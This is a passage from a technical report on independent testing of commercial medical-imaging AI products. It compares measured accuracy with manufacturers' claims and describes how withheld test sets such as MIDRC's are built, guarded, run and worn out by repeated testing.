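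Two of the products estimate a child's bone age, a measure of skeletal maturity, from an X-ray of the hand. Three to five expert readers set the reference standard for 326 patients. The products' typical errors (root mean square) were 0.57 and 0.63 years, compared with 0.68 years for human readers. The differences were not statistically significant. According to MedImaging, the manufacturers are Visiana and Vuno.

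The other seven products look for lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. A chest radiologist set the reference standard for 386 patients using CT scans, which show nodules that are hard to see on an X-ray. The AUC was 0.93 for Lunit's product, 0.90 for Annalise.ai's, 0.88 for Oxipit's and 0.86 for Milvue's. All four did better than the 17 human readers, whose average AUC was 0.81 on a subset of the X-rays. The study found no evidence that the other three products differed from the readers. The readers' experience varied, so beating their average is easier than beating a chest specialist.

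Fracture software has also had good results. *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2025) compares BoneView and RBfracture on emergency X-rays and reports high accuracy and almost perfect agreement between the two. About two-thirds of the cases each product missed were subtle abnormalities, compared with about a fifth of those it found. A test set with few subtle abnormalities would therefore have made both products look better.

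A British study from May 2026 was much less encouraging. Maiter, Taylor and colleagues tested seven products on chest X-rays of 5,235 adults whom family doctors had sent to Sheffield Teaching Hospitals, according to HealthManagement.org's *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection*. Most chest X-ray tests include a disproportionate number of patients with disease, but this one used consecutive patients, of whom only 72 (1.4%) had a confirmed lung cancer that was visible on the X-ray. The hospital's cancer team had confirmed the diagnoses, so the reference standard did not depend on a radiologist's reading of the X-ray.

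| | Lowest product | Highest product | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |

The least sensitive product found cancer in 15 of the 72 patients who had it, the radiologists in 43 and the most sensitive product in 56. Three products found more cancers than the radiologists and four found fewer. All seven raised more false alarms than the radiologists, by between 10 and 2,039. Hill had already pointed to an earlier comparison of four chest X-ray products with worrying numbers of false positives. In Sheffield, false positives most often occurred because a product mistook another condition for a tumour.

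The products disagreed on clear cases as well as borderline ones. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* describes an X-ray of an 86-year-old woman with a textbook sign of lung cancer. Three products found nothing on it, and another marked the right area but labelled it as a collapsed section of lung.

*Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that all seven products had a CE mark, but only one, Qure.ai's qXR, had FDA clearance. The CE mark was therefore of very little use to a hospital in predicting how many cancers a product would find. The study used X-rays from only one hospital and one X-ray system. It also included only 72 cancers, so the 95% confidence interval for the best sensitivity runs from about 67% to 86%, but this uncertainty is far too small to explain why one product found 15 cancers and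 another found 56.

### Company figures beside independent ones

These comparisons rank products against each other, but most omit the manufacturers' own figures. A study from Moscow includes them. The city government began an experiment with AI products in its hospitals in 2019, and companies could join only if they claimed an AUC above 0.81. In *Independent evaluation of the accuracy of 5 artificial intelligence software*, Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues (2024) tested five of the products on 100 chest X-rays, half of them with a nodule confirmed by CT. The analysis covers 95 of the X-rays because of technical failures.

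| Product | AUC: claimed | Measured | Sensitivity: claimed | Measured | Specificity: claimed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsus | 0.92 | 0.96 | 90% | 88% | 86% | 96% |
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR | 0.92 | 0.93 | 79% | 92% | 95% | 81% |
| qXR | 0.92 | 0.92 | 90% | 85% | 82% | 83% |
| FtizisBioMed's program | 0.95 | 0.86 | 90% | 75% | 98% | 96% |
| Care Mentor AI | 0.93 | 0.81 | 86% | 60% | 92% | 91% |

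The results were consistent with three companies' AUC claims. The other two products' AUCs were 0.09 and 0.12 lower than claimed, more than chance would explain. The measured sensitivities and specificities are probably slightly too high for all five products, because the researchers chose each product's threshold using the same X-rays on which they then tested it.

Three radiologists then checked whether each product had marked the nodule in the right place and called it a nodule, this time at the company's preset threshold. Sensitivity dropped to between 33% and 63%, with no false alarms. Arzamasov and colleagues conclude that, on this test, all five products performed below their declared figures. But the companies' figures were for detecting any abnormality, which is an easier task. The comparison of AUCs is also unfair, because the radiologists' checks gave only a yes or no for each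 image. With a single yes-or-no answer, the AUC is just the average of sensitivity and specificity:

AUC = (62.5% + 100%) / 2 ≈ 0.81

This is the figure for Celsus, and it does not depend on how well the underlying scores ranked the patients. The low sensitivities matter more, because a radiologist using the products would see those marks and labels.

The best-known gap between a company's results and an independent test involves a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US maker of electronic health records, sells the model and had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) measured 0.63 on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic has since revised the model, so the lower figure applies only to the version Michigan was using.

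Arzamasov and colleagues cite a systematic review of radiology AI by Kelly and colleagues. In 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by an average of 6% on external data, with changes ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% decline. Regulators have to decide on one product at a time, and they cannot tell from the average which product's performance will fall by 44%. Developers may also have chosen the data for some of these external tests, so fully independent tests could show a different gap.

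### What else can cause a gap

A product may do worse in an independent test than in its manufacturer's test because the manufacturer's test had a favourable case mix, as in the earlier example of advanced and early cancers. There are several other possible explanations, and these studies contain examples of most of them.

One reason results differ is the threshold above which the software flags a patient. In Moscow, Lunit's sensitivity was 13 points higher than the company had claimed and its specificity was 14 points lower, while its AUC barely differed. The software ranked patients about as well as claimed, but the researchers had set it to flag more of them. Thresholds probably also contributed to the spread of results in Sheffield, where the AUCs ranged only from 0.80 to 0.94. Six of the eight products in the English eye study had a second threshold, meant for more severe disease, which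 gave fewer false alarms but lower sensitivity for referable disease.

Changing the reference standard can change the results substantially, even when the images and software stay the same. In Sheffield, the researchers also scored the products against the tumours that radiologists had reported, instead of confirmed cancers. The range of AUCs narrowed to between 0.81 and 0.88, and only four of 15 pairs of products differed significantly, compared with nine when confirmed cancer was the standard. A company's test against radiologists' opinions may therefore hide how much better or worse its product is than a rival's.

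Results also depend on whether a study counts patients whose photographs are too poor to grade. The English programme sends these patients for further checks, so the researchers calculated sensitivity both with and without them. MONA's sensitivity was 84% without them and 75% with them, and a company could honestly report either figure. EyeArt's sensitivity hardly changed.

Software also changes quickly. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Software with CE Mark for Chest X-ray Interpretation* reports that only newer versions of two tuberculosis products, CAD4TB and qXR, matched radiologists at deciding which patients needed further tests. The largest company study of EyeArt is hard to compare with the English result partly because the versions differed. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019), by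 a team that included Eyenuk staff, tested version 2.0 on 101,710 visits to US clinics. The English researchers tested version 3.0.0 and used a broader definition of referable disease, which included mild retinopathy with damage near the centre of the retina.

Products sold for similar purposes can even perform different tasks. The seven Sheffield products sorted their findings into different categories, which the researchers had to convert into a common format, and only two gave a specific result for cancer. *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment* covers three products for lung nodules on CT scans, but only two detect nodules. A manufacturer whose product did badly in such a test can reasonably ask whether the researchers tested what the product was designed to do.

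Researchers could measure how much a manufacturer's choice of cases had raised its figures only by running the same version of the product, at the same threshold and against the same reference standard, on both the manufacturer's cases and the independent ones. None of these studies did that. They give stronger evidence on how products compare with each other, because each study tested all its products on the same patients. Case mix can't explain, for example, why one product found 56 of the same 72 cancers and another found 15.

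### The companies that stayed out

All of these results come from companies that agreed to take part, or at least did not block publication. Eight of 25 companies joined the English study, and Project AIR tested nine of 17 eligible products. In Moscow, seven products could analyse chest X-rays, but two companies refused to let the researchers publish results for their products.

The products that were not tested may well be worse than those that were. The *Supplementary appendix* by Rudnicka and colleagues (2025) lists the reasons companies gave for withdrawing, including a lack of confidence that the product would do well on the London data. Other reasons, such as being unable to deliver the software in time, are weaker evidence of poor performance. Companies whose products were developed on populations similar to London's may also have been more willing to volunteer.

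Six of the eight products in the English study passed the 85% standard for sensitivity, a rate of 75%. The rate among all 25 products could be anywhere from 24%, if all 17 missing products would have failed, to 92%, if they would all have passed. Including more patients would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the missing products. Google and Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye screening product IDx-DR, were among the companies that did not take part.

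Anonymity may affect which companies join a study. Five companies took part in the Veterans Affairs study, which did not disclose which results belonged to which product. Three of them, Eyenuk, Retmarker and the maker of OphtAI, also entered the English study, which would name them. The other two, Airdoc and Retina-AI Health, were invited but did not take part. Two companies are too few to show that naming deters manufacturers, and they may have had other reasons.

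Refusing publication after a test, as happened in Moscow, can distort the evidence more than declining the test. A company that declines can only guess how its product would do, but one that decides after seeing the result can withhold a bad result and allow a good one to be published. The published comparison will then make the products as a group look better than they are, even though the company had no control over the test cases.

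## How a withheld test set is built, guarded and run

The English eye study kept its images on a secure server for a single comparison. A permanent withheld test set is harder to run, because the test holder has to keep adding cases, keep developers away from them and test new products for years. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US collection of medical images, has described its methods in unusual detail. It began in August 2020 to support COVID-19 research. It lets anyone use about 80% of its images and withholds the other 20% for testing.

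MIDRC is funded by the US government, led jointly by three professional bodies in radiology and medical physics, and hosted by the University of Chicago, according to its data-sharing prize entry, *Sharable curated, diverse medical images at scale*. Kinahan reports in *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness* that by 11 February 2025 MIDRC had taken in 567,397 imaging studies and released 189,997. The rest were withheld or still going through quality checks.

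### Defining the task and finding the patients

*Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023), a technical report from a joint group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Health Organization (WHO), puts the collection of cases late in the process, because a test set is useful only for a question that has already been defined. The test holder first defines the task and the intended use, then chooses the quality measures, and then lists the properties the test data need. The group wants a sampling plan precise enough to call for more 70- to 80-year-old women who smoke, for example. It acknowledges that a plan covers only the differences somebody has thought of, so it also wants problems that appear after a product's release to shape later versions of the test set.

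MIDRC instead collects the images first. It accepts what hospitals send, withholds a fifth, and draws a sample for a particular task when a developer asks for a test. One large reserve can then serve many products, but only for the kinds of patients and scans that hospitals have sent. In a batch of 5,000 patients that its researchers used as an example, 2,596 had digital X-rays and only 27 had MRI scans. Withholding a fifth of those 27 would reserve about five patients, too few for a meaningful test.

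### Splitting the collection

*Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how each new batch of patients is divided. The software first looks for patients who are already in the collection and sends their new images to the same part as their old ones. This keeps a patient's images together, even if they arrive years apart, as long as the patient keeps the same ID. A patient who visited two hospitals under different IDs could still end up in both parts.

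The software then sorts the new patients into groups by seven variables: hospital, type of image, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex at birth and ethnicity. Each group contains patients who match on all seven, such as Asian women in their thirties with COVID-19 and a CT scan from the same hospital. Within each group, it randomly assigns about 80% of patients to the open part and 20% to the withheld part, a method called stratified sampling.

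A simple random draw would also give similar parts on average, but any single draw can be unbalanced. If a group has ten patients, a simple draw has an 11% chance of withholding none of them, while stratified sampling withholds two. To measure the difference, Baughan and colleagues split the 5,000 example patients 2,000 times with each method. They left out the hospital variable because the batch represented a delivery from one hospital.

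With stratified sampling, the share of women in the withheld part had a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 points for a simple random draw of 1,000 patients from the same batch. For Asian patients, who made up 6% of the batch, the figures are 0.4 and about 0.7. Baughan and colleagues also report very small p-values for most groups, but these are a poor guide to the size of the benefit because running more simulations can shrink them.

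The method did not help the smallest groups. The six variables in the simulation have 9, 7, 4, 3, 3 and 4 categories:

9 × 7 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 9,072 possible groups

With 5,000 patients, each group has about half a patient on average. A patient who is alone in a group has a 20% chance of being withheld, the same as in a simple draw. The batch had 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and stratified sampling split them no more evenly than chance would. Even a perfect split would have withheld only three or four of them.

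MIDRC researchers later checked the split on 54,185 real patients, of whom 12,629 (23%) were in the withheld part. They grouped the patients by their combination of COVID-19 status, age, race and sex. In 76% of the groups, the counts were within 15 patients of an exact 77:23 split. So the two parts resemble each other, but they may not resemble the country's population or the patients a particular product is for. Whether they do depends on which hospitals contribute and how MIDRC draws the sample for each test.

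A drawback of balancing the parts by hospital is that most hospitals in the withheld part also appear in the open part. A product trained on the open images is then tested largely on images from the same hospitals, with the same scanners and practices, which is the main weakness of an internal split. A product trained on images from other hospitals faces a harder test, so comparing the two would be unfair. MIDRC could restrict the test to cases from hospitals that neither developer had used, but each developer would have to provide an honest list of the hospitals it had used.

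*Development and Application of a Standardized Testset* describes a test set built differently, for Chinese products that detect diabetic retinopathy. Its 6,327 images come from 11 hospitals in 10 provinces and from more than 13 camera models. The team collected, labelled and stored them separately from any training data, so that the test cases would be less similar to those developers already had. This separation is better for testing, but it does not produce an open collection for researchers, which was MIDRC's original purpose.

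### Setting the reference standard

For many tasks, hospital records do not contain the right answer, and the test holder has to pay or persuade doctors to supply it. MIDRC did this for a competition in 2023. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition from start to finish. Its test cases were separate from the permanently withheld 20%, and MIDRC kept them back only until the competition was over, but a permanent set would need the same steps.

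The task was to rate how badly COVID-19 had affected a patient's lungs on a portable chest X-ray. For each lung, a radiologist scores the extent of the cloudy areas from 0 to 4 and their density from 1 to 3. The total runs from 0 to 24:

score = (extent × density, left lung) + (extent × density, right lung)

The organisers included adults with an X-ray taken between one day before and two days after a positive COVID-19 test, and used one X-ray per patient. They ended up with 814 test cases:

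| Stage | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Met the entry criteria | 1,278 |
| Left after radiologists rejected poor images | 1,267 |
| Left after matching severity and demographics | 1,011 |
| Used for practice scoring before the final test | 197 |
| Used for the final test | 814 |

The matching step brought the patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity to within five percentage points of national figures for COVID-19 cases. The organisers also matched the practice and test sets by severity, which they could do only after the X-rays had been scored, so three radiologists had already read the 256 X-rays that the organisers discarded.

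Twenty-two radiologists volunteered to do the scoring. Each first scored ten practice cases, and the organisers accepted only radiologists who rarely differed by more than one point from an experienced chest radiologist on extent or density. Three radiologists then scored each test case independently, and the organisers used the median score for extent and for density.

Even these screened radiologists often disagreed. Armato and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises large differences much more than small ones. The kappa between radiologists' readings ranged from 0.68 to 0.74. The best of the nine algorithms had a kappa of 0.885 with the reference standard.

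This does not show that the algorithm was better than the radiologists. The median of three readings varies less than a single reading, so it is easier to agree with. The same pool of radiologists had scored the training images that the organisers supplied, so an algorithm could have learned their shared habits. A test holder can reduce the first problem by comparing each radiologist, like the software, with a reference standard that the other radiologists set. It can avoid the second by recruiting a separate panel for the test cases.

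### Deciding how many cases to collect

The number of cases depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a product with a sensitivity of *p*, the number of diseased patients needed for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus *d* is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

| Margin around a sensitivity of 90% | Diseased patients needed |
|---|---|
| ± 5 percentage points | 139 |
| ± 3 percentage points | 385 |
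| ± 2 percentage points | 865 |

Testing against a pass mark takes more cases than the first row suggests. Suppose a regulator wants convincing evidence that sensitivity exceeds 85%, and the product's true sensitivity is 90%. The test needs about 360 diseased patients to have an 80% chance of providing that evidence. If the regulator wants the same assurance for women and men separately, or for each of four scanner makers, it needs about 360 diseased patients in each group.

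Rare diseases make this expensive. If one person in 200 has the disease, a test holder has to collect records from about 72,000 people to find 360 people with the disease. Most test holders will therefore have to enrich the set with diseased cases, and they can pick healthy cases at random from the same clinics.

The size of a test set should be judged by its number of patients rather than images. *Joining Forces for Pathology Diagnostics with AI Assistance* (Zerbe, Schwen and colleagues, 2024) describes a testing service that EMPAIA, a German government-funded project on AI in pathology, started in late 2022. Its first test set was for products that measure PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment for lung cancer. The set has more than 1,000 images from only 22 cases. The team stained the tissue with eight different antibodies, which produced over 200 slides, and scanned every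 slide on five scanners.

If the product's errors on two images from the same patient have a correlation of ρ, and each patient has *m* images, then *n* images are worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between images from the same patient, 1,000 images from 22 patients carry about as much information as 43 independent images. EMPAIA's design is still good for the narrower purpose of comparing a product's performance across scanners. Since the same tissue went through every scanner, a change in the product's score must come from the scanner, not from differences between patients. The set can show that a product performs poorly on one maker's scanner, but not how often it will be wrong in a population of lung cancer patients.

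### Locking the set

Once the cases and answers are final, the test holder should lock them so that nobody can quietly drop a case that a favoured product gets wrong. A common tool for this is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single pixel or answer, the hash changes. The test holder can give the hash to a regulator on the first day without revealing any cases, and the regulator can later use it to check that the set is the same. An access log should also record who opened the files, when, and which product and version ran on them.

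Test cases can leak through people as well as through files. The rules of MIDRC's challenge barred entry by anyone who had helped to organise it, seen the test data early or scored test cases, and by their direct reports. A test holder for commercial products would need a similar rule for consultants, since the radiologists best qualified to set a reference standard may also advise manufacturers.

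Baughan and colleagues say that MIDRC will also give developers only summary results from the withheld collection, not results for individual cases. A developer who knew which patients the product got wrong could work out what they had in common and tune the next version to them. Even summary results reveal a little about the set each time, so it gradually becomes a less reliable test with repeated use.

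Withheld cases can leak through the hospitals that supplied them, and this is very hard to prevent. The hospitals keep their own copies of the images and may sell access to them elsewhere. Kinahan lists three paid databases that each offer more than a million examinations. A manufacturer could therefore buy a withheld case, in good faith, from the hospital it came from. Test holders can ask hospitals to promise not to share the cases again, which probably works better for new images than for old ones. They can also compare hashes of the test images with hashes of the manufacturer's training images, although an ordinary hash will miss a resized or compressed copy.

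### Requesting a test, and what the FDA has done with it

Kinahan describes how a developer can have a product tested on MIDRC's withheld images. The developer finishes the product, specifies the clinical task and the intended patients, and submits a request. MIDRC advises on the test and runs the software in a secure, isolated computing environment. Baughan and colleagues add that MIDRC draws the test cases at random from the withheld images, in proportions that suit the task and the intended population. MIDRC then produces one report for the developer and another for the FDA.

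Kinahan does not say whether a developer who receives a poor result can stop the report from reaching the FDA. If developers can, the FDA will see mostly good results, much as readers of the Moscow study saw only the products whose makers had allowed publication.

The FDA has helped to build this route. Two of its staff co-wrote the paper on the splitting method, and Armato and colleagues write that MIDRC withholds the images for future use in the agency's approval process. In *Real world assessment of AI performance towards accelerating development and clinical deployment* (2023), MIDRC said it was "lowering the barrier to AI validation for FDA submissions". It also planned a mock submission with the runner-up in its competition. But none of these accounts names a product that the FDA authorised based on a MIDRC test.

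The FDA has also worked on test data that developers can see. In one project, it recruited pathologists to label images of tumour tissue, aiming to approve the dataset as a tool that any developer could use in a submission. The labels from the pilot study are online, but they vary a lot between pathologists, according to FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, says the FDA's laboratories will also write the operating rules for a marketplace in medical images. The marketplace is meant to help companies whose submissions the FDA has returned with a request for more diverse data.

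Shared datasets save small companies money and give everyone the same yardstick, but they are no substitute for a withheld test set.

### Three ways to run the product

A test runs a company's software on a test holder's patient records, and each party wants to keep its own material secret. ITU lists three arrangements for doing this, which differ mainly in what has to be transferred.

| | Closed environment | Company's interface | Federated testing |
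|---|---|---|---|
| What travels | The product, to the test holder | The cases, to the company | The product, to each hospital |
| What the company can see | The report | Every test image | The report |
| Who could copy the software | The test holder | Nobody outside the company | Any of the hospitals |
| Easiest way to cheat | Submit a different version from the one on sale | Save the images, or have people read them | A hospital drops or leaks cases |
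| Main protection | No internet connection, and a hash of the software | Decoy images, deadlines and new cases | Hashes of the data, and audits |

MIDRC and EMPAIA both use a closed environment. The company packs its product into a container, which bundles the software with everything it needs to run, and the test holder runs the container on its own computers. In MIDRC's competition, teams could first check that their containers worked on 12 practice cases. They could enter up to three algorithms in the final test, and they learned nothing about the results until the competition ended.

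The test holder has to cut the container off from the internet, or the software could send the images to the company. It also has to restrict the output to a fixed format, such as one score per patient, because a program can hide parts of an image in a long output file. A company could still submit a version tuned for the test and sell a different one. The test holder can record the hash of the software it tested so that a hospital or regulator can check whether the product sold is the same.

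Some products are hard to put in a container. EMPAIA's team received some as Windows desktop programs and others as cloud services, and found that containers were the only way to run them all on one platform. By December 2023 it had connected 14 products from eight companies. Some products depended on outside cloud services and would not run on a hospital's own computers. Such a product would need substantial changes before a closed test, and the result would apply to the changed version.

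Testing through the company's interface avoids this work. The test holder sends each image to the company's server, as a hospital would, and records the answer. The company keeps its software private, and the test covers the service customers use. However, the company receives every image, so it could pay radiologists to answer in place of the software, or save the images and train on them later. It would not have the reference answers, but its experts could supply most of them.

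A test holder can make it harder for a company to cheat by having people read the images. For example, it could mix 500 test images with 10,000 decoys and demand all the answers within an hour, so that people would have to read almost three images a second. The company could still save every image, so it is safer to treat the images as public after the test and use new ones next time. This arrangement suits a test holder with a steady supply of new cases, such as a large screening programme.

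In federated testing, the patient records never leave the hospitals. MedPerf, an open-source platform from the engineering consortium MLCommons, works this way. A committee defines the task, the measures and the data format. Each hospital converts its own records to that format and registers a hash of them with a central server. The products go to the hospitals as containers. Each hospital decides whether to run them and sends back only the results.

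Running the test at each site can bring in hospitals that would never send their records to a central collection, and it tests a product on each site's own equipment. When laboratories in EMPAIA's network tried out the products, one product gave poor results in a single laboratory, possibly because of the scanner there. If so, a central test without that scanner would have missed the problem.

But the organisers of a federated test can't look at the cases. They have to trust each hospital to apply the reference standard in the same way and to include every eligible patient. A hospital that had helped to develop one of the products could leave out cases that the product gets wrong. The hash would show that the data had not changed since registration, but not that they were complete. To check that, an auditor would have to visit the hospital and compare the test cases with its records.

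Combining the results also takes care. For sensitivity, the organisers can add up the diseased patients and the ones flagged at each hospital. They can't do the same with the AUC, because it compares every diseased patient with every healthy one, including patients at different hospitals. Suppose that a product gives these scores to four patients:

| | Healthy patient | Diseased patient |
|---|---|---|
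| Hospital A | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Hospital B | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Suppose hospitals A and B each test a model on one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient scores higher at each hospital, so each hospital's AUC is a perfect 1.0. But the diseased patient at B scores lower than the healthy one at A, so the AUC drops to 0.75 if the organisers pool the patients. A threshold of 0.5 would flag both patients at A and neither at B. A report that averaged the hospitals' AUCs would hide this problem, so hospitals should send back each patient's score and reference answer, which reveal far less than the images do.

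The closed environment is probably the best default for regulatory evidence. One body can check the cases, the answers and the software version, and the company never sees the images. The main weakness of this arrangement is that everyone has to trust that body.

### Who should hold the test set

A regulator is the obvious candidate to hold the test set, since it does not sell products or compete with the companies it tests. China has gone furthest with this approach. Its National Institutes for Food and Drug Control, a state laboratory that tests products for the medicines regulator, has built test sets for medical AI. A regulator that holds the test set also sees every result, including the bad ones. But it would be judging products with a test it had built itself, and it might be slow to admit errors in its reference answers. It would also need money to collect new cases every year.

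A public data commons such as MIDRC already has the images and the agreements with hospitals, but its independence depends on where its money comes from. Kinahan calls testing for developers "a route for sustainability", presumably because fees would help fund the collection. MIDRC also advises developers on their tests, and it offered the two best teams in its competition help with the FDA's process. These services are useful, but a body that advises a company on a test and earns money from it has a reason to want the company to pass.

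Professional societies can recruit expert readers more easily than anyone else, and three societies already lead MIDRC. Their members buy and use these products, so they have good reason to want unbiased results. But some members develop AI products, and others may fear that software will replace them.

Companies may suspect any organisation that holds the test set of being a competitor. EMPAIA was a publicly funded project with 59 commercial partners. Zerbe and colleagues say it took considerable effort to persuade companies that EMPAIA was not a competitor, and that the team had to keep repeating "we are not selling anything". A private laboratory that charges for tests would have more difficulty reassuring companies in this way.

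Private laboratories can grow quickly if there is demand, and they may specialise in particular diseases. Amador (2025), in *Ecosystem Capabilities for Total Product Lifecycle Oversight of AI/ML Medical Devices*, argues that only large manufacturers can afford independent validation today, and that shared testing facilities would let smaller ones afford it too. Amador's employer, Complear, sells compliance services to digital health companies and could gain from shared facilities. The cost argument is still reasonable, since 20 companies that share a test set each pay less than if they all built their own.

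If several laboratories compete for customers and each has its own test set, a manufacturer can choose the laboratory reputed to be the most lenient, as it can already choose among Europe's notified bodies. A regulator could prevent this by assigning products to laboratories at random, or by paying the laboratories from a common fund.

### The dispute over assurance laboratories

The United States has already had a public argument about private test holders. The Coalition for Health AI is an industry group whose early members included Mayo Clinic, Duke Health, Microsoft and Google. In December 2023, several of its leaders and two federal officials published a proposal for a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test health AI. Hospitals with large collections of patient records were natural candidates to run them.

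The plan had a conflict of interest, because some of the same hospitals develop AI products or invest in companies that do. A start-up might have had to submit its software to a competitor for testing. In 2024, Republican members of Congress objected that the plan could let large companies and hospital systems act as gatekeepers for smaller rivals. The coalition's supporters could answer that few other organisations had both the patient records and the expertise.

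Medtech Insight's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap* also reported that the FDA lacked the authority to regulate such laboratories, according to Troy Tazbaz, who directed the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence and was one of the two officials behind the proposal. The FDA could have ignored a report it did not trust, but it would have had little power to correct a laboratory that tested its partners' products leniently.

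In October 2024 the coalition published draft rules for certifying laboratories, which would have required the laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Disclosure helps readers discount a suspicious result, but they still have to guess by how much. Barring laboratories from testing products in which they or their owners have a financial interest would be simpler and stronger, though it would exclude some of the hospitals with the best data.

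The coalition lost its government support in late 2025, when leaders of the Trump administration's health department publicly distanced themselves from it and warned that established companies could use it to keep out start-ups. They objected to who would control the testing. That objection applies much less to a public test holder that has no products of its own and does not depend on funding from the companies it tests.

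## How repeated testing wears out a withheld set

A withheld test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if developers never see the images, because each score reveals a little information about the cases. Suppose a developer changes one setting and the next score is a point higher. The product may have improved, or the new setting may just happen to suit the patients in the test set. A developer who keeps every change that raises the score will gradually fit the product to that set. *Healthcare AI* (Badano, 2024), a set of slides from the FDA's research laboratories, lists "train-to-the-test overfitting" as a disadvantage of benchmarks.

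### Choosing the best of several versions

As with internal data, a company can test several versions and report the best, without learning anything from earlier scores. Suppose that 20 versions each have a true sensitivity of 85%, and the withheld set has 400 diseased patients. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured sensitivity and the true one, is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

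If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 88.3% on average. A single version has about a 5% chance of reaching 88%, but there is about a 61% chance that at least one of the 20 will.

Versions of one product tend to miss the same patients, so picking the version with the best score gains less from chance than it would if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, the gain halves, from 3.3 points to 1.7. Errors are probably less correlated between products from different companies, so a ranking of 20 equally good products is likely to put one at the top by luck, even if each company tests only once.

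This problem is easy to correct if the company fixes all its versions before the first test, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that sensitivity exceeds 85%, with at most a 5% risk of being wrong. A single version would have to score about 87.9%, and the best of 20 about 90.0%. The test holder knows how many versions it has run, whereas a regulator reviewing internal data has to rely on the company's count.

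### Tuning a product to its scores

The correction is no longer enough once a developer uses earlier scores to design later versions. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) use machine-learning competitions to show how much a determined developer could gain. The developer submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, and about half of them score slightly above 50% by luck. The developer keeps those and takes a majority vote among them for each case. The vote combines the small advantages that the kept sets have on these cases.

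With 800 test cases, the expected scores are roughly as follows:

| Sets of random answers submitted | Best single set | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53% | 53% |
| 200 | 55% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 74% |

Every entry in the table would score 50% on new patients. Choosing the best of many versions raises the score on the withheld set very little after the first few dozen, but tuning to that set keeps raising it. The error from tuning can grow with the square root of the number of attempts.

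Running the software in a closed environment doesn't prevent this. A developer who can't see the images could write many programs that each turn an image's pixels into an arbitrary but repeatable guess, submit them, and combine the ones that scored well.

An experiment by Dwork and colleagues is closer to ordinary development than submitting random guesses. They created 10,000 withheld records with 10,000 measurements each, none of which had any connection with the answer. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that seemed to predict the answer in both the training data and the withheld data, and combined the most promising 500 into a simple model. The model scored over 63% on the same withheld data, although no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Chance alone would typically move a score on 10,000 records by only half a percentage point, so the large test set gave little protection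 against reuse.

The analyst in that experiment could check each measurement separately. A developer who receives only one overall score per version learns less, but can still learn enough to overfit the test set, as Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk found in simulations (*Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, 2018).

### What happened in real competitions

Repeated testing by real developers seems to wear out a test set much less than these examples suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model. Teams could check their progress repeatedly against one set of cases, and a separate set, used once, decided the final ranking. The analysis found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the reused cases.

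Blum and Hardt also found little sign of overfitting in a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The leading teams did slightly worse on the reused photos than on the fresh ones, probably because the reused set happened to contain more hard photos. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is sometimes mild because people use the scores only to check whether a new version clearly beats their previous best, which reveals little about the test cases.

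Companies seeking authorisation may behave differently from Kaggle teams, who had nothing to gain from fitting the reused cases because they knew that fresh ones would decide the winner. A company could gain authorisation by fitting the withheld set. The photo competition also had 3,600 reused cases, while a medical test set may have only a few hundred diseased patients. A withheld set will probably wear out slowly if companies submit a few versions in good faith, but a test holder shouldn't rely on them to do so.

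### Fewer attempts and less informative answers

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. With three attempts instead of 20, the expected gain from choosing the best version falls from 3.3 points to 1.5, and companies have little opportunity to tune their products to the test. But a company that discovers an ordinary software bug after its third attempt has to wait for new cases. The test holder also has to count attempts by everyone who works on the product, or a company could submit extra versions through a subsidiary.

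Rounding the scores gives limited protection, because Blum and Hardt's attack still works if the scores are accurate only to within 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. For 800 cases that is about 3.5 percentage points, and coarser rounding would make many products impossible to tell apart.

A stricter option is to tell the developer only whether the product passed. If the developer stops at its first pass, it learns only that its earlier versions failed, so it could have decided in advance what to submit after each failure. Tuning the product between attempts therefore gives it no more advantage than submitting a fixed list of versions, and a pass mark of 90.0% is still strict enough for 20 attempts. Dwork and colleagues prove a more general result for a procedure they call SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about the withheld data but limits both the total number of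 questions and the number of answers that signal a problem.

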